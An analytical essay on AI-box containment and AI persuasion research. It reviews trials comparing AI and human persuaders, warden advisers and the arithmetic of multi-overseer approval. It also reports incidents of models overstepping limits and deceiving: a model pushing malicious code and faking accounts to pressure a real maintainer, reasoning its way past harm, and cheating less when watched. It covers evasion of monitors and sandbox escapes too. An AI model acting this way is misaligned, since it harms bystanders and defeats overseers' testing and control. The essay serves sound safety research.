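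People also comply outside the laboratory. Over six months in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 motorists for permission to search them, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns offered people a dollar for correctly guessing how many had agreed, the average guess was 65%.

Most of the students who imagined being asked for their phone predicted that they would refuse, as the defender of the AI box does. Their predictions were a very poor guide to what people did, even though nobody made an argument and fewer than ten of the 103 students in the first study asked why the experimenter wanted their phone. But those students were not there to guard anything, and they probably assumed that a university experiment was safe. Their behaviour is therefore a better guide to how a janitor with a cellphone would act than to how a gatekeeper who has promised to say no would act.

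Role-play can also make people look more resistant than they are. Sakai (2012), in *Effectiveness of a Typical-Person Heuristic for the Prediction of Conformity Behavior*, used a video of an experiment in which a group of actors all gave the same wrong answers about the lengths of lines. The real participants had gone along with the group on 38.2% of the trials where the actors answered wrongly. Forty-eight students watched the video from a participant's viewpoint and answered as if they were taking part, and they conformed on only 12.7% of those trials. Sakai suggests that the students may not have wanted to look like conformists. A gatekeeper in a containment game may similarly have a reputation to protect.

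These students knew that the group was acting, and they only wrote down answers, which is closer to imagining a situation than to living through it. But people who acted out Milgram's obedience study obeyed slightly more often than the real participants. Role-play can evidently overstate or understate how often people give in, so there is no standard correction for the rate at which players release the AI in AI-box games.

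More realistic role-play may predict real behaviour better. *What we say and what we do* compared real and hypothetical choices about whether to profit at another person's expense. People's hypothetical choices came closer to real behaviour as the scenario gained context, and in the most realistic version there was no detectable difference between the two. The groups were small and nobody tried to persuade the participants, but the result is a reason to set AI-box games in a detailed workplace with real procedures rather than in a bare chat between two players.

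### Changing a mind and getting someone to act

A gatekeeper can come to believe the AI is trustworthy and still not release it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs and actions separately in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After about seven minutes of conversation with an AI that tried to persuade them, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than those who had discussed a neutral topic. In the second experiment, which tried other methods of persuasion, the increase was 19.7 points.

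The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. But the second experiment also found no clear link, and the method that changed opinions most in that experiment was the least effective at getting signatures.

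Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. An AI might therefore get itself released by finding a keeper who already sympathises with it and giving them a reason to act. Tests that measure only changes of opinion would miss this. However, signing a petition is a small act, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not claim that the same methods would work for acts that involve more effort or risk.

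In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), people reported what they believed, then whether they would commit to an action in principle, and then whether they would put money behind it. An organiser of AI-box games could similarly have gatekeepers privately record, at intervals, how far they trust the AI and whether they would release it if the decision were real. If many gatekeepers opened the box but wrote that they would never do so in reality, the release rate would mostly reflect their willingness to play along.

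## Trials of AI persuasion against skilled humans

Yudkowsky extended his argument from a human persuader to a superhuman one by assuming that a more capable mind would persuade at least as well. By 2026 researchers could test part of that assumption by comparing real models with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg, Caroline Wagner and colleagues report four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered their main analyses.

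### How the trials measured persuasion

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated their agreement again. Software randomly assigned each person on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o chatted about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. A typical conversation with a persuader lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

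The control group's answers show how far opinions drift without persuasion. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so any systematic difference at the end comes from the conversations. If the control group finished at an average of 45% and the AI group at 58%, the AI's effect would be 13 percentage points.

### Laypeople, champions and canvassers

The human persuaders all had a financial incentive to do well. The laypeople were online workers, and the best tenth of them earned a £10 bonus. Each of the three skilled groups competed for a top prize of £1,000. The tournament winners were the most persuasive of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching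 them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, and none of its leads was plausibly due to chance. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's, and the highest was a debater's, at 9.9 points.

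That debater had been coached by then. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made about half as many claims again. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and trailed by 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI's average over three experiments.)

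Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI wrote 294-word messages almost instantly. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

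The most likely explanation is the number of factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded more. Accuracy seemed to matter little. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

This suggests an easy precaution for anyone guarding an AI: limiting how much it can write and how fast, so that they have time to check its claims. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion, so the limit would remove its advantage over people without making it harmless.

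### Real donations and fading effects

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after the conversation. It compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Relative to the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

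In September 2026 the researchers followed up with the participants. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

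Fading offers little protection, because a gatekeeper has to be persuaded only for as long as it takes to open the box. It does support requiring a delay between the decision and the release. But nobody measured opinions in the days after the conversations, so the follow-up can't show how long that delay would need to be.

### What the trials change in the AI-box argument

The trials provide direct evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations with strangers. In that setting, the possibility that an AI could surpass people at mathematics and remain a poor persuader is no longer a good reason to feel safe. Developers have since released newer models than any in the trials.

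However, the AI won in a less mysterious way than the critic in Yudkowsky's dialogue had imagined. It mostly supplied more claims than a person could type, and it lost its lead when it had to write at a person's pace. The trials therefore give much more reason to fear a fast, tireless persuader than a single irresistible message. AI-box games leave out the advantage the trials measured, because the person playing the AI types at human speed.

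The trials provide much less evidence about the gatekeeper. Participants had no duty to refuse and no warning that their partner would try to change their minds. They lost nothing by changing an opinion, and at most £1 by donating to a good cause. Their behaviour therefore can't be used to estimate how often a gatekeeper would release an AI.

### From a changed opinion to a forbidden act

Opinions can shift by degrees, but a gatekeeper's decision to release the AI is yes or no. The effect of persuasion on that decision depends on how close the gatekeeper was to agreeing at the start.

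The trials measured how far persuasion shifts people, but not how willing a real gatekeeper would be to release the AI beforehand, and the share who would release it depends on both. Suppose gatekeepers' willingness is scored on a 100-point scale, and anyone above 50 opens the box. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, moving everyone up 13 points raises the share who open it from about 0.003% to 0.35%. If the average starts at 30 instead, the same shift raises the share from about 2% to 24%.

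Among people who initially opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. This is the result closest to a reversal. But unlike someone who changes their mind about a housing policy, a gatekeeper who opens the box breaks a promise and goes against an instruction, probably has to explain the decision to colleagues, and can't undo it.

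*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied scams in which a fraudster builds an online relationship before asking for money. Its experiment compared an AI agent with human operators and measured whether participants, who did not know about the AI, did what they were asked. They complied with the AI's request 46% of the time and with the human operators' request 18% of the time. Trust built over a long acquaintance may therefore be a greater danger than anything an AI could say in a two-hour game. However, complying with a partner's request is very different from breaking a rule one has agreed to enforce.

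In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers, much as Moore and colleagues paid their role-players for good choices. The money gave the quiz takers a reason to resist persuasion. They also knew their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a paid human argued for it.

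Those figures overstate the effect of persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone were wrong about 30% of the time. The dishonest AI lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points and the dishonest humans by 8. A gatekeeper's task is also easier than the quiz-taker's in one respect, since refusing is always the safe answer and requires no knowledge of trivia.

A gatekeeper also knows the AI's goal, and this knowledge helps people resist persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) report a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, which nearly everyone had realised anyway. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it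 would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

Orchinik and Rand also found a reduction of about half with a more general warning, which did not noticeably lower people's overall trust in AI. But neither team tested people who had been asked to guard something.

No published trial appears to have combined the features that matter most: a real model, and gatekeepers who know it will ask for release and are paid to refuse. Such a trial would be fairly simple to run, but it would need to be large. Showing with 95% confidence that the release rate is below 1% would take about 300 conversations without a single release.

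### Many conversations and joint approval

Even a 1% success rate would be dangerous for a system that talks to many people. If each conversation has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that a hundred all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the AI has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A deployed model can hold a hundred conversations at once, while a person playing the AI may be exhausted after one evening.

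Requiring two people to agree lowers the chance of success. If each independently says yes 1% of the time, both say yes in 0.01% of attempts (1% × 1%). The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is then about 1%.

The rule has to require both approvals in the same attempt, so approvals should expire quickly. If the first overseer's approval stays valid while the AI tries to persuade the second, the AI has a hundred chances to persuade each of them separately. It then has a 63% chance of persuading each one and a 40% chance of persuading both.

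Yudkowsky suggested several committee versions of the AI-box game, and their failure rates would differ widely. With three gatekeepers who each independently yield 1% of the time, the committee fails in one attempt in a million if all three must agree to release the AI, and in about three in ten thousand if a majority is enough. In another version, the rules require the members to act together, but each is physically able to release the AI alone. That committee fails about 3% of the time, which is worse than a single gatekeeper, so adding gatekeepers helps only if none of them can release the AI alone.

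All these figures assume independence, which can fail in several ways, one of which is that people differ. If 1% of people always give in and the rest never do, a hundred conversations with the same person have only a 1% chance of at least one success, while conversations with a hundred different people have a 63% chance. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. Of the 84 people whose answers they grouped, 44 barely moved, while 40 shifted substantially early on and then drifted partly back. An AI that could choose whom to talk to would look for people like those in the second group.

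Repeated attempts to persuade the same person can also make them more wary. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's success rate fell by about one point with each question. It fell further among people who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one.

People may not learn to discount an AI that is often wrong unless they are shown the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that, for some of them, was wrong every time. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to discount the AI, and it persuaded them 21% of the time. Those who never saw the answers were persuaded 48% of the time. A gatekeeper is more like the second group, because they can't find out which of a contained AI's reassurances were false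 until it is too late.

More contact does not always mean more persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use. For some, it spent eight weeks arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot may have found few openings, so the result is stronger evidence about the difficulty of covert persuasion than about the effect of repeated open requests. It is also a reason not to apply results from attentive survey participants to ordinary use.

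Two overseers are rarely independent. They may have had the same training, rely on the same AI adviser, or trust each other's judgement. If each has a 1% chance of being persuaded, but an argument that persuades the first has a 30% chance of persuading the second, the chance that both agree is 0.3%, thirty times the figure for independent overseers. Meeting as a group may make this worse, as it seems to have done for the role-played boards in the Panalba case. An organisation that adds a second overseer for protection should have the two decide separately, without knowing each other's answer.

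### An adviser who watches the conversation

The AI-box rules forbid the gatekeeper to consult real friends, so those games can't show how much outside advice would help. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, May 2026) tests advice from a second AI, called a "warden". The warden reads the user's conversation with the other AI and, after each of that AI's messages, either sends the user private advice or stays silent. It can't block anything or see the other AI's hidden reasoning.

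The study recruited 120 people online. Each went through four scenarios: choosing between two job candidates, deciding how much file access to give a coding assistant, picking a business strategy to present to a board, and investing in one of three funds. In two scenarios, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or gaining access to the user's entire home folder. In the other two, it was honest. Some participants had a warden in all four scenarios, and the rest had none.

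The hostile AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board presentation. The 19-point drop for the hiring decision could be due to chance.

The 65.4% isn't a release rate, because some people would have picked the weaker candidate or the worse fund without any persuasion, and nobody told participants to protect their files from the assistant. File access is still the closest of the four to a gatekeeper's decision, and it resembles the permissions people grant to AI agents every day.

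The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. The harm may be smaller than this drop suggests, because when the honest coding assistant had a good reason to ask for a folder, users with a warden usually offered something narrower, such as a single file, instead of refusing outright, and a security team would probably welcome that.

Wachowiak and colleagues used a weaker model for the warden than for the adversary, so the protection did not depend on the warden being as capable as the AI it watched. A weaker warden also helped in 16,212 simulated conversations, in which models played the users. The adversary's success rate fell from 34.7% without a warden to 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. The simulations are a less reliable guide than the human study, because no single model playing the user predicted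 people's decisions well.

A warden may have more trouble with an AI that persuades by giving many plausible facts, as the one in the Hackenburg trials did, because no single message has to look manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. The absence of a warning from the warden is therefore weak evidence that a conversation is safe. The adversary in the wardens study also wasn't trained to get past the warden. An AI that expected a warden could write messages that persuade the person without alerting it.

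The remaining 30.4% success rate is far too high for containment. If attempts were independent, an AI facing a warden would succeed at least once in three tries 66% of the time, about as often as it succeeded in a single try without one. A laboratory could make the warden more effective by letting it end a conversation, or by sending its warnings to a second overseer who has not been talking to the AI.

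## Language models in the role of the AI

Everyone who plays the AI in an AI-box game tries to get out, as the game requires. A language model in the same role may not try, and it may identify the situation as a possible test. But the model is a real AI, so if it deceives a stranger to finish a task, we learn that at least one AI system will do this. Yudkowsky's messages to his gatekeepers could show only what a person was able to do.

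### A prison with models on both sides

In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, college students played guards and prisoners until the organisers stopped it because the guards had become abusive. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had language models play both roles. The guard's goal was to keep order. The prisoner's goal was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape, and it had nine messages to persuade the guard. Human readers then judged whether the prisoner had succeeded.

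The researchers ran 2,000 conversations, 400 with each of five models that anyone could download. Mixtral and Mistral2 failed in 73% and 91% of their conversations, for example by switching roles with the other character. The researchers dropped both models, which left 1,200 conversations, and excluded any failed conversations from the success rates.

| Model | Won yard time | Escaped | Tried to escape | Escaped, if it tried |
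|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 65% | 3.4% | 9% | 37% |
| Command-r | 50.5% | 5% | 32% | 16% |
| Orca2 | 23% | 6.5% | 52% | 12% |

The last column is the escape rate divided by the share of prisoners who tried to escape, and is based on at most ten escapes per model. Llama3 escaped least often, mainly because it hardly ever tried, but when it did try, it succeeded more often than the others. Its guard may have been more lenient, since the same model played both parts and Llama3's guard also granted yard time most often.

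When a language model plays the AI in an AI-box game, a low release rate could mean that the model is bad at persuasion or that it declined to attempt any. The organiser therefore needs to record how often the model tries to persuade as well as how often it wins.

The personalities that the researchers assigned strongly affected the prisoner's odds of success. Among prisoners who tried, a peaceful prisoner facing a respectful guard had about three times the odds of one in a pair with no assigned personalities, and a rebellious prisoner facing a respectful guard had nearly twice the odds. An abusive guard cut the odds by more than three-quarters, whichever personality the prisoner had. The guard's personality also largely determined how abusive the conversation became, though some abuse occurred even when neither character had an assigned personality.

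These results are weak evidence about human guards. With a peaceful prisoner, changing the guard from abusive to respectful multiplied the odds of success about thirteenfold (3.11 ÷ 0.24), and the success rate for yard time ranged from 23% to 65% depending on the model. Nobody knows which of these settings, if any, resembles a person. A human guard could also lose their job or face questions from colleagues, while the simulated guard risked nothing by writing that the prisoner could go. Campedelli and colleagues say that replicating human behaviour was outside the scope of their work. The experiment is more relevant to AI systems that oversee other AI systems, such as the wardens that advise users, although the models tested are very old by late 2026.

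### Pressure on a real software maintainer

The UK's AISI also tests advanced models, and it found a much more serious case by accident. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against misuse were off.

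In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through a real software project unrelated to the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations.

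The maintainer could accept or refuse the code, and so was in effect a gatekeeper, but had never agreed to that role and had no warning. In the trials that compared AI persuaders with people, researchers told the models to persuade, whereas here a model turned to social pressure on its own, as a means to something else. This shows that a model can do so, but not that the pressure works, since the only maintainer known to have faced it did not give way.

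The nine runs in 43 are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive approaches. The testers also hadn't told the models not to deceive people, because they believed that models with alignment training didn't need that instruction. AISI also said that the conditions did not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5. Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

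### Telling the model that the target was real

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if the testers had invented them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access, to find out whether this belief explained the attack.

On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real, then let the model continue. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm anyone.

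The additions changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. After about four of them, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, either by preparing a further step or by carrying one out. This result would have been very unlikely if the true rate of continuing were below 86%.

A direct order worked better. When the summary also told Mythos 5 not to attack, the model continued in only three of 25 replays, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. That failure rate would still be unacceptable in a guard, but the model evidently responded much more to the prohibition than to the facts that made it necessary.

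Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three Claude models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Students' predictions that they would refuse to hand over their phones were just as poor a guide to what students actually did. The causes may be quite different, but asking a model what it would do looks like an equally weak safety test.

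Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers on the subject, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of real programmers keep. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the world was made up. Every invalid argument the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the model to continue.

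Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They say their evidence for the cause is indirect because they did not have details of the training. The pattern itself is well supported, and it is hard to explain by a lack of ability, since less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments.

The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider to complete a hacking challenge. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, the main reason it gave when it did not try, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

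| Model | Tried to deliver | Main reason for holding back | Said results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
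| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it judged the attack wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse in a setting where attacking was easier, much as Llama3's prisoner might have escaped more often if it had tried more often.

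### Whether the model was only playing a part

A sceptic could object that Mythos 5 was playing a role. AISI had cast it as the attacker in a hacking exercise, and such exercises often include invented people. A model trained on human writing can imitate a ruthless hacker without any tendency to behave that way elsewhere. Commenters made a similar objection about gatekeepers who released the AI knowing that nothing would happen.

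AISI said in its August statement that it could not be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. It still thought the behaviour deserved attention because it was "possible, sustained, and new". Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the statement.

Even if the model was playing a role, the fake accounts existed and the maintainer was a real person. An actor who fires a loaded gun, believing it holds blanks, can still wound somebody. A model connected to the internet can do damage while playing a role, whereas the AI player in an AI-box game can only use words, and the worst outcome is that someone gets upset.

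Four earlier incidents show this more clearly, because the models had good reason to believe the fiction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact, a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million, and found no other case as severe, which suggests such incidents are rare.

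This reply shows that the behaviour is dangerous, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's question of how the model would act if it understood its situation. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was a character, telling it the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack, but in the replay it didn't.

Another objection is that the replay was itself a simulation, so a model that ignored the statements about a real maintainer may have correctly disbelieved them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it was too aware of being in a simulation. They found relatively little such reasoning in Mythos 5 and do not think it undermines their main findings. The model could still have suspected a simulation without writing it down, and ruling that out would require an experiment with a real victim, which nobody should run.

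A developer also cannot rely on a model to recognise when a situation is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, although the work was real. At that rate, models would suspect a simulation in about 7,600 of every million real tasks. If a model behaves badly whenever it thinks nobody can be hurt, some of those tasks could go seriously wrong. The researchers therefore recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

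### What a model suspects and what a gatekeeper knows

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. A human gatekeeper knows the exchange is a game because both players agreed to play. That agreement may distort the release rate, but everyone knows it applies to every game. A model's suspicion, however, varies from one run to the next, may be mistaken, and may not appear in anything it writes.

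A model's belief that it is being tested can also bias the results in either direction. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will overstate the danger. It may also behave better than usual because it thinks somebody is judging its conduct, in which case the test will understate the danger. Gatekeepers face similar opposing pressures from the lack of real danger and from concern for their own reputations.

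Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs of the 100 scenarios. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. It is therefore unlikely to have behaved badly for the judges' benefit. The newer Claude models attacked far less, but they also mentioned a possible alignment test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say with confidence whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

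Older models seem to have reacted less to being watched. Campedelli and colleagues told some of their guards and prisoners that the conversation was part of a study inspired by the Stanford experiment, and it made little difference to how abusive they were. In November 2026, peralice tried something similar on two recent Claude models in a task that tempted them to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%.

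This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the method is sound, because the two versions of the task differed only in that line. Comparing them measures how awareness affects behaviour, which counting suspicious remarks cannot do.

### Why a suspicious model is hard to judge

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, mentions that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

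A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the latter property evaluation invariance. Anthropic's audit examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its words, and in 43% of transcripts it linked awareness of a test to some choice the model made. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size of the effect, or even of whether it made the model look better or worse.

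Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves in 10% of the other runs. If it never suspected a test, 100 test runs would almost certainly expose it, because the chance of seeing no misbehaviour would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, it misbehaves in only 0.4% of runs (4% × 10%), and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 runs is 67%. Testers should then expect a clean record from a dangerous model as well as from a safe one.

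Bad behaviour also becomes harder to interpret, because the model may have broken the rules only after deciding that nothing was real. But it is still more informative than good behaviour from a model that suspects a test, which shows very little about what the model does the rest of the time. Misbehaviour in a test shows that the model can and will misbehave under some belief about its situation, and Mythos 5 showed that such a belief can be false.

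In one test close to the original idea of the box, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

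If the refusal rate was the same for the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped from it unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (36% × 45%). That figure could be far too low if the model refused because it suspected a test. If it would never refuse in reality, and succeeded as often as it did here, the rate would be 45%. The figure could also be far too high, because the model may have tried only because the researchers asked it to, or because it thought the sandbox wasn't real. Varying what the model believes about the test, as peralice did with a single line, might show whether the figure is too low or too high, but repeating the same test would not.
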